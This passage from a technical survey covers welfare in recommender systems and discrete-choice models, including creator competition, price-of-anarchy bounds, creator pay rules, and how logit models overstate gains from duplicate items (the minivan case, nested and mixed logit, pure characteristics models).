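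Mladenov and colleagues prove that gains also diminish in a model that doesn't use the logsum. Their platform chooses one provider for each request, and a user's utility is the sum of the rewards from those matches. The highest achievable welfare is submodular in the set of providers the platform keeps, so an extra provider adds less when the platform already keeps many others. Keeping an extra provider can even reduce welfare, because the platform has to send it enough users for it to survive.

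The problem is NP-hard because providers need a minimum audience to survive. If every provider suits exactly three users and needs all three, giving every user a good match means finding providers that divide the users into groups of three with no overlaps, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Mladenov and colleagues instead point to the special case in which no provider needs an audience, but that case is easy because the platform can keep every provider.

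Mladenov and colleagues prove that a fast method can achieve at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. Their experiments use a quicker method without that guarantee. It first solves an easier version of the problem, in which the platform can keep a fraction of a provider, and then rounds the fractions. In early tests, this method did at least as well as adding providers greedily.

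They compared this method with sending every user to the closest match, in simulations with 50 providers, some on popular topics and some on niche ones. With one recommendation per user in each period, an average of 34.4 providers remained under closest matching and 42.0 under the new method. Average welfare was −5.68 under closest matching and −3.40 under the new method, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match for everyone.

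Another experiment gave each user four recommendations per period and varied how quickly their value fell from one to the next. The new method kept 34.2 providers when all four counted equally and 47.2 when each counted for only a tenth as much as the one before. Closest matching kept 11.8 in both cases. Niche providers are easier to support when returns diminish faster, because a user who has already had one good recommendation loses little if the next goes to a provider that needs the audience.

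Average welfare was about a third higher under the new method than under closest matching in both cases. However, some of the best-served users were worse off, because their attention kept the other providers from leaving. The simulated providers could only stay or leave, whereas real creators often change what they make to attract a larger audience.

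## User welfare when creators compete

A platform can only list videos that someone has made, and creators decide what to make partly by what it will earn them. Yao and colleagues give the example of a site with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. Users are best off with videos on both topics, but if a creator can earn more from a share of the sports audience than from the whole travel audience, nobody makes travel videos.

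### The game

In Yao and colleagues' model, each of n creators chooses one item to make from a set of possible items, at no cost. As before, scores lie between 0 and 1, and each user picks from a top-K list by the logit rule. Total welfare is the sum of the users' logsums.

The platform pays creators by *engagement*, which here means the total utility that users get from a creator's item, shocks included. Since the chosen item's expected utility equals the logsum whichever item it is, a creator's expected pay from one user is

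pay = P(i) × logsum

On the earlier list of videos A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 1, the creators earn 0.31, 0.83 and 2.27. These amounts add up to the logsum of 3.41, so the creators' total pay equals the users' total welfare.

Each creator earns more than their video adds to welfare. Removing C would lower the logsum by 1.09, removing B by 0.28 and removing A by 0.09. Creators earn more than this because they also earn money from users who would have been almost as happy with another video. They may therefore crowd into a popular topic even when one more video there does users little good.

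A real platform can't observe the shocks, so it would have to base creators' pay on something like watch time or likes. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when such a measure tracks users' utility imperfectly.

### Equilibrium and the price of anarchy

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no creator can earn more by changing only their own choice. This game may not have one, because a tiny change in a score can push an item off a list and abruptly cut its creator's pay. Yao and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over everyone's choices under which no creator could raise their average pay by always making one particular item while the others follow the distribution.

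Creators can reach such an equilibrium by trial and error. If each creator's average pay eventually comes at least close to what their best single item would have earned over the same period, the frequencies of the creators' joint choices approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a guarantee for all coarse correlated equilibria also holds for Nash equilibria.

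The *price of anarchy* is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that users lose no welfare to competition, and a value of 2 means that they can lose half of the best attainable welfare.

### Why the loss is at most half

The proof compares a creator's pay with their contribution to welfare, which is how much the logsum would fall if the creator left and the platform filled their place on a user's list with the next-best item. Yao and colleagues show that pay is always at least c times the contribution, and they find c from the list with the lowest ratio of pay to contribution. This list has one perfectly matched item with a score of 1 and K − 1 items with a score of 0, and the replacement would also score 0.

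Write b for exp(1/β) − 1, so that the exponentials on this list sum to b + K. The creator of the matched item earns β log(b + K) times their choice probability, (b + 1)/(b + K). Their contribution is β log(b + K) − β log K. Dividing the pay by the contribution gives

c(β, K) = (b + 1) log(b + K) / [ (b + K) (log(b + K) − log K) ]

At β = 0.1 and K = 5, the pay is 1.00 and the contribution 0.84, so c is 1.19.

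Now let s be the items that creators make in equilibrium and s* the items that would give the highest total welfare. Imagine that one creator at a time switches to their item in s*, while the others keep making their items in s. Then

W(s) = total pay in s
≥ total of what each creator would earn by switching alone
≥ c × total of what each switched item would contribute
≥ c × [W(s and s* together) − W(s)]
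≥ c × [W(s*) − W(s)]

The first inequality holds at equilibrium because otherwise some creator would switch. The second is the comparison of pay with contribution. The third follows from submodularity, and the last holds because removing items can't raise welfare. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the same steps apply to averages over the distribution.

Rearranging gives

price of anarchy ≤ 1 + 1/c(β, K)

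This is 1.84 at β = 0.1 and K = 5. Since c is never below 1, the price of anarchy is never above 2. It can get close to 2 only when c is close to 1, which happens if the list has one item or if β is close to 0 and users almost always take the top item. A larger K or β raises c and lowers the bound. Tim Roughgarden developed this general method, known as a smoothness argument.

Yao and colleagues also conclude that no other way of choosing K recommendations could beat the top-K list by more than a "tiny fraction" of the best attainable welfare, but their theorem doesn't establish this. At β = 0.1 and K = 5, it allows the top-K list to lose up to 46% of the best welfare, so it doesn't rule out a much better policy.

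### When every creator picks the same topic

To show that large losses can happen, Yao and colleagues construct a game with one large audience and many small ones. One version has 100 creators, 10,000 football fans and 99 niches with 116 fans each, at β = 0.1 and K = 5. Any creator can serve any audience. A video scores 1 for the audience it suits and 0 for everyone else.

If every creator makes football videos, each one earns about 116 from football fans and 18 from niche fans, who pick at random from five videos that don't suit them. A creator who moved to a niche would win nearly all of that niche's 116 fans but lose all the football fans, because the other 99 creators would fill their lists. The creator would earn slightly less overall, so nobody moves.

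Total welfare is 13,458. In the best outcome, five creators make football videos, which is enough to fill the fans' lists, and the other 95 each serve a niche. Welfare is then 22,704, or 1.69 times as high, which is not far below the bound of 1.84.

Yao and colleagues describe their bound as tight, but they prove a matching lower bound only when β log K is at most 0.2. At β = 0.1 this covers lists of up to seven items, and at β = 0.5 only lists with a single item. With a large number of creators, the lower bound in this range runs from 1.5 to 2. The lower bound therefore doesn't establish how large the loss is on the long lists for which the upper bound is lowest.

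### Paying creators for views

Many platforms reward creators for *exposure*, the number of users who pick their items, regardless of how much those users enjoy them. According to Yao and colleagues, platforms use exposure more for new creators and engagement more for established ones. In their model, rewarding exposure can harm user welfare far more than rewarding engagement.

Suppose a site has two users, ten creators and lists of five videos, with β = 0.1. Nine creators can make only videos that score 0 for both users. The tenth can make either a specialist video, which scores 1 for the first user and 0 for the second, or a bland one, which scores 0.18 for both.

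| Tenth creator's video | Expected views | Engagement pay | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Bland | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

A creator paid by views makes the bland video, and users get 40% of the welfare they could have had. Paying by engagement leads the creator to make the specialist video instead. If the list has only one place, the loss under payment by views has no limit, because a bland video with any score above 0, however small, wins both users.

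### What the simulations found

Yao and colleagues ran simulations in which half of the users belong to one large group and the rest to smaller groups of random sizes. As in the football example, each creator serves one group. For games with up to five creators, they computed the worst coarse correlated equilibrium exactly. For larger games, the simulated creators learned over 5,000 rounds using Exp3, a standard algorithm that makes a creator more likely to repeat choices that brought high rewards. The table gives the worst result from ten random games.

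| β | K | Theoretical bound | Five creators, worst equilibrium | Twenty creators, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.14 |

The results fall with K and β, as expected from the theorem, and stay well below the bound. The figures for twenty creators may be too low, because the best outcome is hard to find in large games. If the search misses it, competition looks more efficient than it is.

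In another set of simulations, creators had a safe option that moderately pleased everyone. With K = 2, β = 0.1 and more than ten creators, user welfare under exposure pay could fall below half of its maximum. Engagement pay did consistently better, but its advantage shrank as K or β grew. This follows from the pay formula, since a longer list or a larger β brings users' logsums closer together in relative terms, making engagement pay nearly proportional to views.

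The most favorable results come from the MovieLens film ratings, which Yao and colleagues used to predict how 6,040 users would rate 3,883 films. Each simulated creator could choose from 500 randomly drawn films, and a film scored 1 for a user with a predicted rating of at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The creators learned for 1,000 rounds, with K = 5 and β = 0.1. When creators chose at random 10% of the time, the ratio of the best welfare to the average welfare was 1.10 with five creators, 1.03 with ten and 1.02 with a hundred. The ratio was much worse, at 1.51, when five creators either almost never experimented or chose almost entirely at random.

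These runs probably make competition look better for users than it is on a real platform. A popular film can get a rating of 4 from people with different tastes, so a creator who aims for the largest audience also serves many other users. Making a good film is also no harder than making a bad one. Even so, the creators produced more drama, the most popular genre, than would have been best for users.

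### Do longer lists make competition efficient?

Yao and colleagues emphasise that the price of anarchy approaches 1 as K grows. But it is a ratio of logsums, and so depends on an arbitrary zero point. A list of K items that all score 0 is worth β log K, and a list of K perfect items is worth β log K + 1. Each user's welfare must lie between these two values, so any two outcomes differ by a factor of at most

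1 + 1/(β log K)

This is true whatever creators do, even if they try to make users miserable. It also approaches 1 as K grows.

The next table compares this simple bound with the theorem. The last two columns apply both ways of measuring welfare to the football example, still with 100 creators, 10,000 football fans and 99 niches. Each niche has 116, 228 and 578 fans in the three rows respectively, always few enough that every creator still makes football videos.

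| β | K | Simple bound | Theorem | Football example, logsum | Football example, gain over a list of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.21 | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.82 |

The theorem improves most on the simple bound when lists are short or β is small. At β = 0.1, the simple bound doesn't fall below 2 until lists have more than 22,000 items, whereas the theorem's bound is never above 2. The improvement is much smaller on long lists, where the theorem's bound exceeds 1 by approximately (1 − exp(−1/β))/log K and the simple bound exceeds 1 by 1/(β log K). Both excesses shrink at the same rate as lists grow. At β = 1, the theorem's excess is about 63% of the simple bound's, and for larger β the two become almost equal.

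The last column subtracts β log K from every user's welfare, so that a list of K zero-score videos has zero welfare. At β = 1 and K = 10, 85% of the users in the example see ten videos that don't suit them at all. Measured relative to a list of zeros, the best outcome provides 1.82 times the benefit of the competitive outcome, so users miss 45% of the benefit that creators could have provided by choosing different topics. The logsum gives a price of anarchy of only 1.05 because it also includes 2.30 per user for having ten options, however bad they are.

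Longer lists even make the niches less attractive to creators in this example. At β = 1, the first creator will leave football for a niche only if it has more than 100 fans when lists have one place, about 350 when they have five, and about 600 when they have ten. This is because niche fans more often pick a video that doesn't suit them when the list is longer, and the money then goes to that video's creator instead of the niche creator.

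The guarantee of at most 2 also depends on the zero point. Suppose the platform paid creators according to the gain over a list of zeros, with β = 1 and K = 10. A niche fan would then gain 0.159 from the only suitable video, but its creator would earn only 23% of that, because the fan would pick the video only 23% of the time. The creator would earn less than they contribute, so the proof would fail. All the creators would stay with football even if each niche had 2,700 fans, and the best outcome would provide 4.9 times as much benefit as this one.

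Moving the zero point barely affects the MovieLens results at β = 0.1, since five zero-score films have a log-sum-exp welfare of only 0.16. If the best outcome gave every user five good films, the ratio for five creators would rise from 1.10 to 1.12. The theorem and these simulations are therefore good evidence that competition can work well when scores predict choices closely, but they don't show that a platform can fix creators' incentives by making its lists longer.

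### When another creator joins

A new creator can't lower users' welfare if everyone else's content stays the same. This is no longer guaranteed once creators respond, even in Yao and colleagues' game. Suppose there is one football fan and one travel fan, and each user's list has one place. The only creator can make a general video, which scores 0.8 for both fans, or a sportier one, which scores 0.9 for the football fan and 0.6 for the travel fan. The creator earns more from the general video, so they make it, and total welfare is 1.6.

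A newcomer then offers a football video that scores 0.85 for the football fan and 0 for the travel fan. If the first creator kept its current video, welfare would rise to 1.65, but that creator would lose the football fan and earn only 0.8. It earns 1.5 by switching to the sportier video, which wins both users and leaves the newcomer with no viewers. Welfare is then 1.5, less than before the newcomer arrived.

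The theorem guarantees that equilibrium welfare is at least a fixed fraction of the best attainable welfare, which entry can't lower. The guaranteed minimum therefore never falls when creators join, though actual welfare may fall. In the MovieLens runs, average welfare rose with the number of creators.

Entry looks less helpful when quality costs money. In the model of *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, producers choose how good to make their content, and the platform can recommend only the best item to everyone. If an item's cost is the square of its quality, the equilibrium formula gives an expected quality for the recommended item of

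n / (1 + 1.5(n − 1))

for two or more producers. A lone producer would get the whole audience anyway and so would make no effort. The arrival of a second raises the quality of the recommended item from 0 to 0.80, but with ten producers it is 0.69, and with a very large number it approaches 0.67. Each producer is less likely to win as the field grows, and so invests less.

The average quality of everything on the platform falls much faster, from 0.67 with two producers to 0.18 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) gives a general reason. If n creators share a fixed pool of money, their average pay shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They can't keep spending more than they earn, so unlimited entry would drive average quality to zero. This needn't harm users much if the platform can find the best items, since the recommended item in the contest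 model is still quite good when the average one is nearly worthless.

Zhu and colleagues also find that entry may stop by itself. When pay depends on rank and only the top few creators earn anything, a newcomer with the same costs as the incumbents can't expect a profit if the incumbents don't change their behavior. A platform can also charge an entry fee and add the money to the pool, which can raise quality by discouraging creators who would make little effort.

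User welfare also depends on how the platform enforces quality. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies producers who make new content in every period. Standard learning algorithms respond so slowly to changes in quality that producers' effort falls towards zero. One remedy is to stop recommending anyone whose quality falls below a threshold. But P identical producers each get only 1/P of the audience, so the platform can't set the threshold above the quality that this share will pay for. If cost is the square of quality and producers value the next period's income at 90% of today's, the highest sustainable quality is √(0.9/P). This is 0.67 with two producers, 0.30 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred.

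Hu and colleagues avoid this decline by giving each producer a separate target, and a separate audience if they meet it. If all users want the same thing, quality can then stay at 0.95 however many producers there are. The simplest way is to send everyone to one producer, who loses the whole audience if quality slips. When tastes differ, the platform can do better by having producers specialise. In both cases, the platform raises quality by limiting direct competition.

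None of these effort models includes random user tastes, so an extra producer adds no variety. Under the logit model, extra options would offset some of the lost quality if users' lists grew with the number of producers.

Two other recent papers describe how extra competitors can fail to help. In the model of *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), the platform has only an estimate of each user's tastes. At a pure Nash equilibrium, where creators don't randomise, every item on the list matches that estimate exactly. Welfare then depends on how accurate the estimate is, so adding another creator can't raise it. Zheng and colleagues consider a new platform joining a market where platforms report how relevant their items are. The newcomer can improve the best available item, but platforms have an incentive to distort their reports. Without a check on credibility, there is an equilibrium in which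 every platform distorts its reports as much as possible, and the resulting bad choices can cancel the gain.

### Rewarding creators who serve neglected users

After their top-K theorem, Yao, Li and colleagues looked for better ways to pay creators. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) studies a game in which just over half of the users follow one trend and each of the others has a separate interest. It considers pay rules, including engagement and exposure pay, that reward better matches and never reduce creators' total pay when one of them improves. Under any such rule, every creator follows the trend, and with many creators users lose at least 1/(K + 1) of the best attainable welfare.

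Welfare in this game is a weighted sum of the scores on a user's list. Higher places get more weight, and there are no shocks. The loss therefore depends on how users divide their attention. If only the top item matters, users lose half of the maximum welfare, however long the list is. With the weights in the paper's experiments, which fall from 1 for first place to 0.39 for fifth, the loss is about 25%.

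Their alternative makes a creator's reward depend on the creators ranked below. In the simplest version, each creator in the top K earns their own score minus the score of the creator in place K + 1. If more than K creators serve the same users equally well, they all earn nothing from those users, so some of them have a reason to serve other users. With suitable rewards, when one creator changes strategy, the change in their net income always equals the change in total welfare, so the best outcome is an equilibrium. In the trend game every equilibrium is optimal, but other games may also have worse ones.

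Creators must still reach a good equilibrium, and they may not see which users lack content. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) simulates creators who make small changes and keep those that increase their reward. The simulation has five creators and five users, one with central tastes and four around the edges. Each creator could serve a different user, but two settle on the central user and another stays between two of the outer users, serving neither well. When the platform halves the reward for serving the central user, the creators spread out and cover all five.

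They also tested the idea for three weeks on a large short-video platform. Each arm had 3% of the platform's users and 3% of its creators, and users saw videos only from creators in the same arm. In the treatment arm, the platform showed new videos more widely to groups whose satisfaction had been falling. Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the number of topics the average user watched rose by 0.71%.

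The experiment shows that the policy increased likes, but not that changes in what creators made caused the increase. The platform altered its recommendations directly, which could have raised likes even if creators had changed nothing. Activity among popular creators was 0.2% lower than in the control arm in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, so three weeks may have been too short to see their response.

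## Correcting for items that resemble one another

The logit model gives every item its own independent shock, even if the item is a copy of another one. In the standard example, a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. Fares and timetables stay the same, so the commuter should still drive half the time. But if the modeller enters the blue bus as a third alternative with the same score, the logit model gives each alternative a probability of one third. With β = 1, the logsum also rises by log 3 − log 2, or 0.405, although only the colour of some buses has changed.

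The same thing happens when a platform lists a video twice. If the list has videos A, B and C, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, β = 1 and no outside option, adding a copy of C raises the logsum by 0.510, from 3.408 to 3.918. The predicted probability of watching C in either version rises from 66.5% to 79.9%. Real users would gain nothing from the copy and would watch C as often as before. With a thousand copies of C on the list, the logsum would be 9.91.

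### How to spot the fault

One test is to split or merge catalogue entries that users can't tell apart; any resulting change in measured welfare is an error. Suppose a platform reorganises its database so that every video has one entry for phones and another for televisions, and the analyst's model counts both. Without an outside option, every logsum rises by β log 2, although users can watch exactly what they could before.

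Refitting the model can hide this error. If the analyst estimates a separate score for each entry, the two versions of C each get half of C's viewers, so each score falls from 3 to 2.307 and the logsum stays at 3.408. The error returns when the analyst uses the model for prediction. For example, the model predicts that deleting one of the two entries lowers the logsum by 0.404, when the true loss is zero.

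An experiment can also reveal the fault. Suppose the platform hides one version of C from a random group of users. The refitted model predicts that the users who would have chosen it will spread over the remaining videos in proportion to their popularity (independence from irrelevant alternatives), which would raise the other version's share of choices from 33.3% to 49.8%. If the two versions are copies, its share will instead rise to 66.5%, and A and B will gain no viewers.

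### The minivan

The best-known measurement of this problem comes from Petrin's *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002), which estimates how much buyers gained from the minivan. Chrysler launched the minivan in 1984 as an alternative to the station wagon and sold 170,000 in the first year. The paper uses sales, prices and features for 2,407 vehicle listings between 1981 and 1993.

The sales figures suggest that the minivan mostly replaced a close relative. Station wagons fell from 10.3% of the market in 1983 to 8.9% in 1984, when minivans took 1.6%. If minivans had drawn buyers from all other vehicles in proportion to their sales, station wagons would have fallen only to 10.2%. (Other things changed that year too, including a jump in sales of sport-utility vehicles.)

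Petrin compared four models. The first, a plain logit, understates how much buyers dislike high prices, because attractive features missing from the data make a car both more expensive and more popular. The second corrects for this with instrumental variables, which are measures related to a car's price but not to those missing features. The other two are *mixed logit* models, in which households differ in how much they value each feature. One uses only market data. The other is also fitted to survey data on who bought what, such as the average family size of minivan buyers (3.86, compared with 2.58 for all households).

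The table shows the average payment, in 1982–84 dollars, that 1984 minivan buyers would have needed to be as well off without minivans. Petrin divides this payment into the part due to the vehicle's observed characteristics and the part due to the shock, both relative to the buyer's second choice.

| Model | Average gain per buyer | From observed characteristics | From the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
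| Logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Logit with instrumental variables | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Mixed logit, market data only | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Mixed logit with household data | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

In the first three models, minivan buyers on average prefer the observed characteristics of their second choice and buy the minivan only because of a large shock. In the second model, a tenth of them would have needed at least $20,000 to give up their minivan, while the average minivan cost $8,722. The characteristics account for most of the gain only in the last model, where the shock's share falls to 32%.

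The gain formula from earlier explains the size of the logit figures. An item with a small choice probability p adds about βp to the logsum, so the average gain per person who picks it is about β, whatever the item is. Petrin estimates the weight on price in the second model at 0.13 per thousand dollars, so the gain is about $7,700 per buyer, close to the $7,414 in the table. The model would have given nearly the same figure for any other vehicle with a small market share.

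Petrin prefers the last model, partly because its other predictions are more believable. It predicts an average income of $36,091 for minivan buyers, compared with $39,476 in the survey, while the mixed logit without household data predicts $99,018. But the survey contains only 120 minivan purchases, and even the preferred model includes a separate shock for every vehicle.

Resemblance also affects who benefits. In the preferred model, consumers gained $367 million in 1984, $157 million of which went to people who didn't buy a minivan, mainly because makers of similar vehicles cut their prices.

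### A new dimension for every product

Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, trace the problem to how the models treat differences that the analyst can't see. Each new product brings its own independent shock, as if it differed from all existing products along a new dimension, so products never get closer together as more are added. By contrast, when shops are spaced evenly from one end of a street to the other, the average distance between a pair of them falls from the full length of the street with two shops to half that length with five.

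In *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, Bajari and Benkard (2003) work out how logit models and their close relatives behave as the number of products grows without limit. No product ever has a perfect substitute. The share of the chosen product's utility that comes from its observed characteristics tends to zero. The probability of buying nothing also tends to zero, unless the scores of nearly all the products fall without limit. A model of mobile phones would then predict that people with no reception at home will buy one if shops stock enough varieties.

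Ackerberg and Rysman propose two corrections that estimate from the data how fast the space of unseen differences grows. In the additive version, products sell through shops, and the shocks belong to the shops. A product sold in R shops counts R times in the sum of exponentials, which is the same as adding β log R to its score. When a new product arrives, it takes over some of the existing shops, so every other product's R falls at a rate the analyst estimates. The possibilities range from the ordinary logit model, where the number of shops grows in proportion to the number of products, to a model where the number of shops is fixed.

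In the multiplicative version, the scale of the shocks shrinks as the number of products grows. Ackerberg and Rysman give the example of breakfast cereals, which at first differed in taste and healthiness, while some recent ones may differ only in the colours on the box.

They tested the standard approach on simulated data from 1,000 markets with two to ten products each. They generated choices with crowding built in, then fitted a nested logit model, which the next part explains, without any correction. The table shows four of their twelve cases. The price elasticity is the percentage change in a product's sales when its price rises by 1%, and the welfare gain is the gain from increasing the number of products from two to ten.

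| Crowding in the simulated market | True elasticity | Estimated elasticity | True welfare gain | Estimated welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of shops | −1.19 | −32.06 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Nearly fixed number of shops | −1.18 | −1.62 | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Shocks shrink slightly | −1.55 | −2.01 | 135.1% | 145.0% |
| Shocks shrink strongly | −2.14 | −3.98 | 23.6% | 53.8% |

The uncorrected model overstates the percentage gain in eleven of the twelve cases. In the top row its gain is almost right, but only because it estimates that the products are nearly identical, which makes its price elasticity very inaccurate.

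These tests favour the corrections, because the data follow the crowding process the corrections assume. Ackerberg and Rysman also simulated products spread along a line, which neither correction describes exactly. The multiplicative correction estimated price elasticities much better than a standard mixed logit when the unseen differences mattered, but neither correction gave realistic welfare figures.

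They also applied the corrections to 428 American Yellow Pages directories from 1996. Going from one directory to eight raises welfare by over 400% in the standard logit model, by 145% with the additive correction and by 109% with the multiplicative one. It is plausible that the corrections reduce the gain, but each additive adjustment is smaller than its standard error, and few areas had more than five directories.

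Both corrections depend only on the number of items, so they are the same for a copy as for something new. With a fixed number of shops, the copy of C still raises the measure by 0.222, because C and its copy together now occupy half of the shops instead of a third. Adding video D, which has a score of 0, lowers the measure by 0.255, because D takes shops from better videos. This makes sense for shelf space, but less sense for a web page where A, B and C remain as easy to find as before.

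### Nested logit

The *nested logit* model lets the analyst say which items resemble one another. The analyst sorts the items into groups, called nests, and items in the same nest have correlated shocks. A nesting parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much they differ (this λ has nothing to do with the marginal utility of income). At λ = 1 the shocks are independent, and as λ approaches 0 they become identical. The correlation between two shocks in a nest is 1 − λ². Expected utility is

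β log Σ over nests [ Σ over items in the nest exp(vᵢ/(λβ)) ]^λ

An item alone in its nest contributes exp(v/β), as in the ordinary logit. Two identical items in one nest contribute

[ 2 exp(v/(λβ)) ]^λ = 2^λ exp(v/β)

In this example, C and its copy share one nest, and A and B each have their own. C alone contributes 20.086, and A and B together contribute 10.107. At λ = 0.5, C and its copy together contribute 2^0.5 × 20.086, or 28.405, so the total is 38.513 and its logarithm is 3.651. The gain from the copy is then 0.243, compared with 0.510 at λ = 1. As λ goes to 0, 2^λ goes to 1 and the gain disappears.

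Resemblance also affects which items to offer. If there is room for two videos, ranking by score picks C and its copy. Under the nested model, that pair has a value of 3 + 0.693λ, while B and C together have a value of 3.313. Adding the copy to C is therefore better than adding B only if λ is above 0.45.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose the nests. Fosgerau, Monardo and de Palma (2021), in *The Inverse Product Differentiation Logit Model*, point out that nests must form a hierarchy and that its order is often unclear. They quote a study of beer in which it was unclear whether drinkers of imported light beer think of it first as imported or first as light. Their model lets groups overlap and is still easy to estimate. It also allows complements, where making one product more attractive raises demand for another.

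Estimates of λ can also be wrong. If a new product takes all its customers from one rival, the estimate will imply that the two products are nearly identical. Ackerberg and Rysman describe a town where a second burger chain takes over one of the first chain's two restaurants, and with it half of the first chain's customers. People mostly go to the nearest restaurant, so even if the food is the same, a price cut by one chain would win over only some of the other's customers. A nested logit model fitted to these data would have a λ of 0 and predict that the smallest price cut would win over all of them.

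As long as λ is above 0, adding copies of an alternative to a nest also raises the measure without limit. At λ = 0.5, a thousand copies of C would raise it from 3.408 to 6.47.

### Mixed logit

In a mixed logit model, each person has their own weights on the items' features. Items with similar features appeal to the same people, so they compete mainly with each other. The analyst averages the logsum over the distribution of weights and doesn't have to define nests, but needs data on the features that matter.

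A mixed logit can predict choices well and still mismeasure welfare. Suppose half of all commuters give driving a score of 5 and any bus 0, and the other half have the reverse scores, with β = 1. Adding the blue bus lowers the share who drive only from 50% to 49.5%, but it raises the average logsum by 0.348, nearly as much as the 0.405 in the plain logit. The logsum rises this much because each bus still has its own random shock, so people who prefer buses gain from choosing the better of the two.

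The error in dollars usually shrinks when features explain more of the choices. The shocks are then small relative to the weight on price, so each unit of the logsum is worth fewer dollars. This is why Petrin's figures drop sharply as the model improves.

Estimation is also harder because the computer has to search for the best parameters by simulation and can settle on the wrong ones. Brynjolfsson, Chen and Gao avoided the method partly for this reason in *Gains from Product Variety* (2022). They cite work by Christopher Knittel and Konstantinos Metaxoglou, who found that the estimated price elasticity of a market's best-selling product could vary by a factor of two to four depending on the search procedure.

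### Models without item-specific shocks

A *pure characteristics* model drops the item-specific shocks. A person's utility depends only on the item's characteristics and on how much that person values each one. The characteristics can include one that the analyst doesn't observe, such as overall quality. A copy has the same characteristics as the original, so everyone gets the same utility from both, and adding the copy doesn't raise welfare.

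Gains from variety are also limited. Suppose that users differ only in how long a video they want, with ideal lengths spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. With n well-spaced videos, the average user is 5/n minutes from their ideal. Going from one video to ten brings the average user 4.5 minutes closer, but going from ten to a hundred adds only another 0.45 minutes. In the logit model, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Berry and Pakes (2007), in *The Pure Characteristics Demand Model*, note that in models like the video example, the gain from each new product eventually falls to zero, often exponentially fast.

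These models are hard to estimate because choice probabilities no longer change smoothly with the parameters and can be exactly zero. Berry and Pakes's most exact method took about ten times as long as the usual one in small simulated markets. Approximating the models by keeping the logit shocks but making them tiny produces exponentials too large for the computer. *Flexible Demand Estimation and Zero Market Shares* (Lima, 2024) develops a faster estimator that covers both pure characteristics models and mixed logit and can handle products that nobody buys.

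Berry and Pakes also simulated a computer market in which the pure characteristics model was true. When the price of the cheapest product rose by 1%, its sales fell by 11.0%, but a mixed logit model fitted to the data predicted a fall of 1.8%. Yet the mixed logit estimate of the total welfare gain over three years was $259 per person, close to the true $266. Fitting the model to the sales data had given the products lower scores, which roughly cancelled the extra benefit from the shocks.

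This result is reassuring for an analyst measuring how much a whole market has improved, but it is weaker evidence about the value of variety. Prices in the simulation fell by about 30% a year and quality rose, so extra products were only one source of the gain. The comparison also used a single simulated data set.

### Which repairs keep the useful properties

The earlier arguments for monotonicity and submodularity hold for any shocks, as long as existing items keep their utilities when the list grows. Nested, mixed and pure characteristics models all meet this condition, so the guarantee for greedy selection applies to them under the same assumptions as for the logit model.

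| Model | Gain from the copy of C | Monotone | Submodular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.510 | Yes | Yes |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.243 | Yes | Yes |
| Mixed logit, user with these scores | 0.510 | Yes | Yes |
| Pure characteristics | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Additive correction, fixed number of shops | 0.222 | No | No |
| Multiplicative correction, β falls from 1 to 0.5 | −0.024 | Not always | Not always |

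Welfare in nested logit is submodular only if λ is at most 1, but estimates of λ are sometimes higher. At λ = 2 and β = 1, with an outside option at 0, the first of two zero-score videos in a nest adds 0.693 to welfare and the second adds 0.916. Fosgerau and colleagues' model doesn't guarantee submodularity either, because it allows complements.

Ackerberg and Rysman's corrections make the utility of existing items depend on the length of the list, so adding an item can lower welfare. In the Yellow Pages data, adding a second directory lowers welfare from 0.25 to 0.20 under the multiplicative correction. Ackerberg and Rysman expect that such falls would largely disappear if they required the adjustment to change smoothly with the number of directories. Penalties for the effort of choosing, covered in a later section, also make welfare depend on the length of the list.

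### Do pure characteristics models understate variety?

The logit model assumes that every new item differs from the rest in a new way. Ackerberg and Rysman object that pure characteristics models may go too far in the other direction, because they don't allow a new item to differ in any new way. If an analyst describes videos only by length, topic and overall quality, the first video with a new style of humour looks like a copy of an old one, and the model misses the new video's benefit. The size of this error depends on how many of the relevant characteristics the analyst can measure.

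Bajari and Benkard also warn that estimated price elasticities can be implausibly high when a model has no shocks and assumes that everyone knows about every product. Buyers in such a model abandon a product as soon as a near-copy becomes cheaper, but in practice many buyers may not know that the near-copy exists.

One compromise keeps only some of the shocks. *A Hybrid Discrete Choice Model of Differentiated Product Demand* applies this approach to personal computers, with a shock for each buyer and brand but not for each product within a brand. In simulations, the model's welfare changes are closer to those of the pure characteristics model, and its markups are closer to those of mixed logit. A model of a video platform could similarly include a shock for each creator but not for each upload, so that a new creator would add variety but a re-upload would not.

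### Recent estimates of the value of variety online

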